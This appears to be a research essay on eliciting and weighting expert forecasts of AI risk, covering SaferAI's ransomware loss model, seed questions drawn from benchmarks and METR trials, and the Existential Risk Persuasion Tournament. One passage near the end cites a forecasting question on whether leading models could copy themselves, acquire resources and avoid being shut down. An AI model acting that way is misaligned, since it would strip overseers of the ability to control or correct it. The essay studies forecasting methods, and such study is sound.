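The 6.4% is a product of probabilities, one for each stage of the attack. One stage is lateral movement, in which the attacker gets from the first machine to others on the network. SaferAI put the chance of success at this stage without AI at 65%, with a range from 50% to 80%, and used Cybench as the indicator for how AI would change it. The best AI model in late 2025 solved 55% of Cybench's puzzles. With help from a model at that level, the most likely chance of success rises to 70%. If nothing else changes, the yearly loss rises from $102 million to about $110 million.

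The 70% comes from the simulated experts, whose answers SaferAI also published as a table for this scenario. The human experts expected AI to raise total losses by much more, in some comparisons more than ten times as much. The two sets of estimates were close for probabilities but far apart for quantities such as the number of criminal groups. Even the simulated experts were very unsure about quantities. Their 90% interval for the number of groups runs from about 4 to 58, which by itself could change the total by a factor of 15, while their interval for lateral movement, from 45% to 86%, could change it by a factor of less than two.

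To combine the nine human experts' answers, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every part of the model from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the result is an equal-weight average of their distributions for the total. This preserves their disagreement, whereas averaging their quantiles would have lost much of it.

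The average loss can depend heavily on how wide the experts' ranges are. With AI models at the level of late 2025, the estimated losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two. SaferAI attributes the two decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the experts' narrow ranges. The method calculates a quantity's mean by adding its lowest value, its highest value and four times its most likely value, then dividing by six. Suppose the number of attacks without AI is most likely 2 but could be anything from 1 to 15, which gives a mean of 4. If an expert says that with AI the number is most likely 3, and certainly between 2 and 4, the mean falls to 3 even though the most likely value has risen.

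SaferAI also looked for signs of overconfidence by testing whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The test compares experts with one another rather than with the truth, so it doesn't measure calibration. An expert who was confidently right when the others were wrong would do badly. SaferAI recognizes this and doesn't use the results to set weights.

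Only the model's estimate of losses without AI has been compared with real data. In the model, the 10 groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to everyone SaferAI thinks is in the business, this comes to about $600 million, while a firm that tracks cryptocurrency payments counted $813 million in 2024. The figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only about a fifth of the loss per attack in the model, and the rest is the victims' recovery costs. The comparison also doesn't test the experts' estimates of what AI adds, which are the main purpose of the model.

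### Many small questions or one large one?

SaferAI's program calculated the total from the ransomware experts' estimates of its parts. A simpler study would describe an AI model to the experts and ask them how much it will add to yearly losses. People who work on AI risk disagree about which approach gives the better answer.

Small questions are easier to think about. A specialist in network intrusions knows something about how often attackers get from one machine to the next, but may have little sense of worldwide losses. Small questions also make it easier to ensure that all the experts have the same situation in mind. Even in the pilot, which covered a single step, the experts had to ask how well the company defended itself and how long the criminals had. A question about total losses leaves far more details unspecified. Separate answers also show a company which stage of an attack AI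 helps most, so it can defend against that stage first. *Uncertain Judgements*, a standard textbook on elicitation, cites studies that favor breaking questions up, but these date from 1988 to 1996, long before anyone tried this with AI.

The main objection is that the total may depend on things the model leaves out. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses grow, firms will spend more on defense and governments may step in. AI may also help companies find the flaws in their own software first. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for all of this, whereas SaferAI's model holds defenses constant and doesn't adjust the number of attacks as profits change.

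Experts' agreement about each step can also be misleading. If they would still disagree about the total, they probably disagree about how the steps fit together. SaferAI decided how to combine the steps, so its calculated total hides that disagreement. SaferAI argues that experts who disagree about a total may just be imagining different scenarios, which narrow questions help to prevent.

The error in a total depends on whether the errors in its parts are related. Suppose the total is the product of ten parts and an expert is typically off by 20% on each. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the total is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. If she overestimates every part by 20%, the total is 6.2 times too high. The pilot suggests that related errors are a real danger. An expert who overrates what hacking puzzles reveal about real attacks will probably overrate AI's effect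 on every step the model ties to a puzzle score. The same mistake would also distort her direct estimate of the total, but it wouldn't be multiplied ten times.

SaferAI hasn't yet compared the two approaches, mainly because experts' time is expensive. But each expert's questionnaire could end with a question about the total at little extra cost. If her answer were far from the total calculated from her other answers, the analyst could ask her why and learn either that the model is missing something or that she hadn't thought the total through. Until someone does this, the small questions look better for finding out where experts disagree. The direct question seems at least as trustworthy for estimating the size of the losses, because attackers' and defenders' reactions could easily matter more than any single step.

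## What could serve as seed questions about AI?

To weight AI experts by their performance, an analyst needs questions about AI whose answers she can learn during the study but the experts don't already know. A small Delphi panel in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) put validating forecasts among the highest priorities for research on AI forecasting. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Good seed questions are hard to find because many of the best-informed experts work for the companies that produce the answers, and because a single new model can change many answers at once.

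### What makes a good seed question

Cooke and Goossens distinguish questions from the experts' own field from questions in an adjacent field, where they can still make an educated guess. They also distinguish answers that don't exist yet from answers that exist but are unknown to the experts. The table applies their ratings to invented questions for a panel on cyber losses.

| Subject | Answer doesn't exist yet | Answer exists, but experts don't know it |
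|---|---|---|
| Network attacks (own field) | Best: how many of 50 simulated networks will a new model break into in next month's test? | Good: how long did professionals take to break into one of these networks in an unpublished test? |
| Software development (adjacent field) | Good: how much time will AI save programmers in a trial that starts next month? | Weakest: how much time did AI save them in a trial that has ended but isn't published? |

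Adjacent questions are useful only if people who do well on them also do well on the target questions. Cooke and Goossens admitted in 1999 that they had no direct proof of this. Their indirect evidence is the experiment from the first section, published in 1988, in which teachers outperformed their students only on technical questions. Skill on general-knowledge questions did not predict skill on questions from a person's own field, so Cooke and Goossens advise against questions such as the population of Wroclaw. One experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, but the rule is sensible, because a question about Wroclaw can show whether an AI expert is careful about things she hardly knows, but not whether she can judge the limits of her knowledge on a subject she has studied for years.

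Hanea and Nane add that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions. They cite two studies in which people who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Seed questions should also require experts to weigh several sources of uncertainty, as the target questions do, instead of testing their memory.

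Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a study with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of at least a day. Cooke and Goossens want at least ten for each subfield. SaferAI's ransomware model covers at least two subfields, since knowing how attackers move through a network is different from knowing how many criminal groups there are. So it would need at least 20 seed questions, on top of the 50 best guesses each expert already has to make.

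Writing the questions also leaves fewer experts for the panel. Hanea and Nane strongly recommend consulting a couple of specialists, who then can't serve on the panel because they have seen the questions. Losing two people would matter to SaferAI, which had to approach 43 to find nine.

### Where the answers could come from

| Source of answers | Main cost | Who may already know | Target it most resembles |
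|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished runs of a known benchmark | Computing and some staff time | The model's developer and anyone who has run the same test | Future AI capabilities |
| Held-out evaluations | Writing new tasks and keeping them secret | The testers and any company they have briefed | Future capabilities, including dangerous ones |
| Human baseline times | Skilled people's wages | The participants and the testers | Time horizons |
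| Randomized trials | Wages, staff and months of waiting | The researchers | How much AI helps people do something |
| Incident counts | Very little, if an agency already collects them | The agency's staff | Yearly losses or deaths |
| Prices and computing power | Very little | Suppliers and their largest customers | Dates of AI milestones |

Benchmarks are the easiest way to get many answers. An analyst can run a released model on a test for which nobody has published its score and ask the experts to predict the result. Held-out evaluations are safer because the testers keep the tasks secret, so developers can't train a model on them. Sarma and colleagues recommend strict controls on access to such tests, since researchers have found questions from widely used benchmarks in models' training data. Secrecy also makes the experts less likely to know the scores.

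In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks in June 2022. On a set of competition math problems, they predicted 12.7% and the best model reached 50.3%. On a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate tampering, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%. These were well-formed seed questions because each had a fixed date and a numerical answer that nobody yet knew.

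Some benchmark questions are too easy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a 1995 AI textbook that plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. If extending a line answers the question, a good score may show only that the expert looked at the chart. Questions about computing power have the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power can help predict AI progress because they follow from the economics of hardware. Questions about these trends are therefore relevant to a panel on the date of AGI, but answering them well is little evidence that an expert understands ransomware.

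Incident counts are closer to the losses that a cyber panel wants to estimate. The yearly cybercrime total that victims report to the FBI, which the LEAP panel already forecasts, would cost the analyst nothing, but it gives only one answer a year. Asking about each type of crime or each state would give more answers, although a change in victims' willingness to report crimes would affect all of them. Counts of AI incidents based on news reports can rise simply because journalists become more interested in AI.

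### Trials of AI's effect on programmers

Randomized trials resemble the most important target questions because both compare outcomes with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They completed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use the AI tools of early 2025.

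Hardly anyone expected this. Before the trial, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%. Machine learning experts predicted 38% and economists 39%, even though METR had told both groups of experts about the trial's design, the software projects and the participants' experience with AI.

This would have made a good seed question if METR had asked for quantiles. The experts predicted only the trial's point estimate, which isn't enough to measure their calibration. An expert who expected a 38% saving but thought a slowdown quite possible was less wrong than one who expected the same saving and ruled a slowdown out, but both would have given the same answer.

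The experts may also have relied on the same evidence. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had found in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI cut the time by about 21% in a trial with 96 Google engineers, although the confidence interval was wide. Becker and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which the reduction was 56%. The experts' forecasts were almost exactly halfway between the two results. This may be a coincidence, but anyone who based a forecast on the published trials would have erred in the same direction. The Google result would be a poor seed question today, because people who follow the subject may remember it.

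Trials are expensive. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour for tasks that took two hours on average, so their pay alone came to about $74,000. Twenty such trials would cost about $1.5 million, whereas SaferAI's entire study with human experts cost about $10,000. A panel with a budget like SaferAI's could not run enough trials for a full set of seed questions, but it could ask about trials that others are already running.

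A trial like this one could also provide questions about human working times. An analyst could describe 20 of the tasks to outside experts and ask how long each one took. This would test knowledge relevant to time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It wouldn't test judgment about AI's effect on any one task, because the programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without it. METR has published the data from this trial, so the tasks would have to come from a newer one.

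METR's next trial shows that a seed question can fail after the experts have answered it, if the study meant to settle it gives an unreliable result. METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and began collecting data in August 2025. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown). METR considers these figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

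METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than the trial measured. If it was 30%, an expert who had judged this correctly would have been far off on a question about the new programmers' measured result, while a colleague who thought AI was nearly useless would have looked accurate. The analyst could drop the question, but only under a rule the parties agreed on before anyone saw the scores.

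Surveys are much cheaper. METR (2026) published one in May that asked people how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of their work around March. METR considers surveys useful alongside other evidence but flawed, mainly because respondents have difficulty with complex quantitative questions. Even after finishing the 2025 trial, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. A seed question about a survey's results would mostly test how well experts predict other people's beliefs about AI.

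### Two forecasts about biology

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired certain capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

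According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had reached a level of performance on a virology test that most of the study's participants didn't expect until after 2030. The model scored 44% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties.

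The question came from the experts' field, and its answer arrived years before most of them expected. But an analyst should be wary of using questions about dates as seeds. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert gives dates for 20 milestones, and the study ends at her 5% quantile for each. About one milestone will arrive before the study ends. If the analyst scores only the milestones that have arrived, this expert misses every scored question, because each date falls below her 5% quantile. Scoring this way favors experts who expect fast progress. Steinhardt avoided the problem by fixing the date and asking what the score would be then.

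Another forecast was about whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a research group, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in mid-2025 and released the results in 2026. The participants attempted a sequence of tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Of those with access to AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, and the institute collected forecasts of this trial's results from people who did not yet know them. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity or virology experts.

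This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1988 experiment, even though generalists did better than specialists in the specialists' own field. Forecasting skill is different from general knowledge, and superforecasters practice it on many subjects. They may also simply have expected less from AI, a habit that would have helped them here, though it hurt them in Todd's comparison. We can't tell from one trial whether they judged the evidence better.

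Chance also had a large effect on the answer. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. Experts must therefore allow for chance as well as the effect of AI. Small counts are also hard to express as quantiles. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who expects one coral reef in ten to become diseased. The only lower count she can give as her 5% quantile is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. It would be better to ask about the separate laboratory tasks, since at least as many people must have completed each task as completed the whole sequence.

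The forecasters saw only a loose connection between this trial and the target. They predicted that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. After they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk also fell in a much narrower range. Hanea and Nane allow analysts to give experts their results on the seed questions before asking the target questions. But when the answer to a seed question is also new evidence about the target, as it was here, the analyst should collect target estimates before revealing it and let the experts revise them afterward.

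In these examples, language models did better on tests than forecasters expected but helped people less than expected. There are too few cases to call this a pattern, and METR's later trial suggests that AI has since become more helpful to programmers. But scoring a panel only on language-model tests would have given more weight to people who expected fast progress, while scoring it only on trials would have given more weight to skeptics. The cyber target depends both on how capable the models are and on how much those capabilities help criminals. Its seed questions should therefore include both test results and trial results, and the parties should agree on the proportions before anyone knows the answers.

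### When one surprise changes many answers

The calibration score assumes that questions are independent, but a new model that is much better than expected will probably exceed the experts' forecasts on programming, mathematics and hacking at the same time. An expert who underestimated the model misses on all three because of one mistake.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with an effective number of questions. If n questions all have the same correlation r with one another, then

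effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

To see where this comes from, suppose the analyst records 1 when an answer is above the expert's median and 0 when it isn't. If the n questions are independent, the average of the results has variance v/n, where v is the variance of one result. If each pair of results has a positive correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, because each result is correlated with the n − 1 others. The effective number is the number of independent questions that would give the same variance, which is n divided by this factor. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3, it is 20/6.7, or about 3.

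A calibrated expert expects half the answers to be above her medians. If 20 questions are independent, the probability that 16 or more answers will be above her medians is 0.6%. With a correlation of 0.3 between questions, the standard deviation of the share above her medians rises from 11 to 29 percentage points. A result of 16 out of 20 is then about one standard deviation from what she expected, so it is weak evidence that she is poorly calibrated.

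| Number of questions | Effective number if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number of questions can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them. If r were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the limit would be about 3.3. An analyst would need many past AI forecasts with known answers to find a realistic value.

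The effect on the weights can be very large. Suppose the two experts on cyber losses each answer 20 questions about benchmark scores and are equally informative. Progress is faster than Expert B expected, and five results fall above his 95% quantiles. The table compares the experts' scores when the 20 questions are treated as independent with their scores when the analyst keeps the same share of results in each interval but uses N = 3 in the formula.

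| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 9, 8, 2 | 0, 6, 9, 5 |
| Calibration score with N = 20 | 0.83 | 0.011 |
| Weight with N = 20 | 99% | 1% |
| Calibration score with N = 3 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Weight with N = 3 | 61% | 39% |

If the analyst wrongly treats the questions as independent (N = 20), she gives Expert B almost no weight, and a 5% cut-off would exclude him. If she allows for the correlation (N = 3), the weights are much closer to equal. On the target question from the first section, the combined chance that losses rise by less than $100 million is 49% with N = 20 and 32% with N = 3. The N = 3 calculation is only a rough illustration, because the chi-square approximation is poor for so few questions and Hanea and Nane advise against using a smaller N in this way.

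Seed questions are better when they depend less on one another. Cooke and Goossens allow several from the same experiment if there are enough other experiments. Suppose the analyst uses five groups of four questions, on benchmark scores, working times, trial results, crime reports and hardware prices. If the correlation is 0.3 within each group and zero between groups, the effective number of questions is 10.5, compared with 3 if all twenty were correlated at 0.3. Zero correlation between groups is optimistic, because a much better model could affect several of them. The analyst could also ask about differences, such as how much better a model will do on one test than on another, since a general jump in ability would partly cancel out.

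### Insiders and outdated tests

Employees of AI companies may know the results of tests that outsiders haven't seen. This can make a poor judge of uncertainty look like a good one. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the true answer only 60% of the time, with his misses split evenly between high and low. On 20 questions, a typical result would give him a calibration score of 0.006. If he has already seen five of the answers and puts narrow intervals around them, his score rises to 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If he has seen ten, it rises to 0.62. The narrow intervals also raise his information score.

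Leaving company employees off the panel would remove some of the people who know most about current models. The analyst could instead ask panelists to declare which results they have seen and skip those questions, but scores based on different numbers of answers are hard to compare. It is safer to collect the forecasts before an outside group runs the tests. A developer may still have run similar tests on its own model, so some questions should cover things AI companies don't measure, such as how long professionals take on new tasks.

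The questions also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, with the best models scoring close to the maximum. If every expert expects a score between 97% and 99%, the analyst can't use the question to distinguish between them. Hanea and Nane note that experts who estimate very high percentages sometimes give 100% as their 95% quantile, which would leave a 5% chance of a score above 100%. The analyst should therefore choose tests on which current models score somewhere in the middle, and check the scores again just before the interviews.

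The answer can also change if a benchmark's makers correct wrong answers or remove faulty tasks after the experts have made their forecasts. The question should therefore name the benchmark version, the model and settings, and the date of the run. Even then, an analyst can't reuse the same questions for long. A measurement of how fast particles settle on grass could test experts for years if it stayed unpublished, but AI questions may need replacing for every panel.

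### Automated question writing

AI systems could reduce the work of finding new questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents news articles and company forecasts and had them search the web and draft questions about future events. Other agents made the wording precise and rejected questions that were unclear, uninteresting or hard to resolve. The system kept 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts and later looked up the answers.

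An experienced forecaster checked 100 of those answers by hand. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. In a separate, less favorable review, human forecasters accepted about three quarters of a sample, found 17% trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or flawed.

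In a study with 20 seed questions, a 5% error rate means one wrong answer on average. A single question can noticeably change an expert's weight, so a person should check every answer. Bosse and colleagues' checker needed about 13 minutes per answer, so checking 20 would take less than four and a half hours. Automation would save more time in drafting, because it could give specialists dozens of candidate questions to choose from.

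The existing system isn't ready for this use. Its question set covers 12 topics, none of which is AI, and its questions have yes-or-no answers, whereas the classical model normally uses quantiles for numerical quantities. Hanea and Nane say that the standard software doesn't score yes-or-no questions, that reliable scores for them would require many more questions, and that a study shouldn't mix the two kinds. An analyst would have to change "Will the model score above 60%?" to "What will the model score?" and test the system again, because its error rates might differ for numerical answers.

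Writing questions automatically also doesn't make their answers independent. Bosse and colleagues removed duplicates and found that even questions on the same topic mostly concerned separate events. But 121 of the 1,499 questions were about diplomacy in the Gaza war, and one ceasefire or breakdown in talks could have decided many of them. Similarly, a system that reads AI news could write 20 different questions whose answers all depend on the next major model.

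## Does accuracy on seed questions say anything about rare or distant risks?

Performance weighting relies on the assumption that experts who do better on the seed questions will also do better on the target questions. The weights still favor the better experts if everyone does worse on the targets but the ranking stays the same. If the ranking changes, though, the weighted estimate can be worse than a plain average.

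When experts predict how a radioactive plume will spread, their accuracy on seed questions is a fairly safe guide to their accuracy on target questions. Suppose the seed questions are about the spread 1 kilometer from the source and the target questions are about the spread at 10 kilometers. Experts use much the same theory and field data for both distances, so an expert who trusts a model too much at 1 kilometer will probably do the same at 10. Researchers can check this by paying for a few measurements at 10 kilometers.

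Accuracy on seed questions is much weaker evidence of how well an expert can judge the risk of human extinction caused by AI. That risk depends on how capable AI becomes, whether developers can make it behave as they intend, how much control people give it and how governments react. Questions about benchmark scores test an expert's judgment of AI's capabilities but reveal little about their judgment of the other factors. Nobody has had feedback on the target question either, because the event has never happened.

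Accuracy can also change with how far ahead people forecast, even on a familiar task. Dutch weather forecasters were better calibrated for periods up to 12 hours ahead than for later ones, although they soon learned the outcomes of both. Short-range seed questions would therefore have overstated their calibration at longer range. But this finding describes the forecasters as a group. It doesn't show whether the best individuals at short range were also the best at long range, which matters for weighting them.

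### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The closest thing to a test of this inference for AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament had 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them.

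Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and the organizers paid prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful. Everyone forecast the risks of extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

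| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| The same, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

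For each specific cause in the table, the experts are specialists in that subject. They agreed with the superforecasters about natural causes, where forecasters can start from the historical record, so they didn't give higher numbers for everything. The two groups were also fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive, with medians of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. They disagreed much more about its effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

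Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think this fits a pattern in which people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. If so, seed questions have a serious weakness, because experts may reason more carefully about questions they know someone will check.

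The gap between the superforecasters and the experts may partly reflect who took part. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to participate. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long worried about AI.

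### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the institute had answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions by mid-2025. (The 172 presumably counts each date or part of a question separately.) Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

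| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An analyst could use these results to weight the groups. For each outcome, the analyst would divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. This treats the four outcomes as independent, but one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains most of them. If the four questions together provide only as much evidence as one typical question, the odds are 2.8 to 1. The combined estimate of the probability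 of extinction from AI is 1.7% with equal weights, 2.3% with odds of 2.8 to 1, and 3.0% with odds of 65 to 1.

Questions about climate technology would have favored the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

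Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, so combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right group would have. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, so a high score on them may reflect caution more than insight into AI.

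The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so weighting participants by short-run accuracy would probably have changed the risk estimates very little. Accurate forecasters could still be better judges of extinction risk, even if their average estimate is the same as everyone else's. The correlations don't test this, because nobody knows which estimates are right.

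The result may reflect the questions more than the forecasters. Before the answers were known, the organizers found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made similar short-run forecasts, so the two groups could hardly have differed much in accuracy.

### Looking for questions that separate the two sides

In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for better questions, ones that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. The worried participants initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptics put it at about 0.1%. (The project's summary gives 20% and 0.12%.) According to Karger, the best question they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

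One of the questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics put the chance of this by 2030 at about 1% and said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If their probabilities were consistent, the opposite result would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. By their own estimate that result was about 99% likely, so they would probably learn very little from the answer.

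An analyst could still use the answer to score people on both sides, even if they say that the seed questions hardly bear on the target. They might be wrong about that, since stubborn people also say that new evidence wouldn't change their minds. But to overrule them, the analyst would need evidence from other cases in which short-run accuracy predicted long-run accuracy.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI (extinction or a severe collapse in population and well-being) within the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics gave 30%. To distinguish the groups, the seed questions would have to test how soon disaster follows once AI is powerful enough, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

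More of the original tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over five to eight. That would test the inference over a longer period, but it still would not test it for extinction.

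### Political forecasts over 25 years

Some longer forecasts do have answers. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored probability forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts covered whether particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because change is slow but not negligible, affecting 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

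At short range, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy fell faster with time on border changes. This gives some support to using short-range seed questions on the same subject, because an early advantage was a sign of knowledge that lasted. But the study covered only two subjects, so the pattern depends on a single comparison. It also compared groups with different training, whereas the classical model relies on differences between individual experts.

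Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for forecasters to think. They also tested how much the results depended on events that might have gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. One event can therefore change a ranking of forecasters, even over 25 years.

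A longer period also requires a different calculation. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4%

People tend to underestimate how fast yearly risks add up. A forecaster who averages a 1% yearly risk instead of compounding it will answer 1% for the century. Seed questions about the next year couldn't distinguish this forecaster from one who compounds correctly, because both would answer 1%. An analyst could catch the mistake by asking for estimates over several periods and checking that they are consistent, but consistency wouldn't show that the 1% yearly estimate was right.

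### How many cases a rare event needs

Even with accurate records of the right kind of event, scoring forecasts of rare events takes a very large number of cases. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance in each case and another gives it 1%, and an analyst starts out thinking that either is equally likely to be right. Each time nothing happens, the first forecaster had given that result a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.99. The odds in favor of the first therefore rise by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the analyst needs n cases such that

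(0.999/0.99)^n = 20

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905 ≈ 331

After ten cases without the event, the odds are still only 1.09 to 1. Evidence builds up much faster for common events. If the forecasters had said 30% and 60%, six cases without the event would have been enough.

The 331 cases also have to pass without a single event. Even if the 0.1% forecaster is right, there is a 28% chance of at least one event in that many cases. One event would cut the odds in her favor by a factor of ten, from 20 to 1 to about 2 to 1. She would then need roughly another 250 uneventful cases to return to 20 to 1.

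An AI analyst would struggle to find so many comparable cases. Suppose each case is the release of a leading AI model and the event is a disaster that the model causes within a year. With 30 releases a year, 331 cases would take 11 years, and the last models would differ so much from the first that they would hardly be comparable. The cases also have to be independent. By the formula in the previous section, even a correlation of 0.01 between them would limit the effective number of cases to 100, however many there were.

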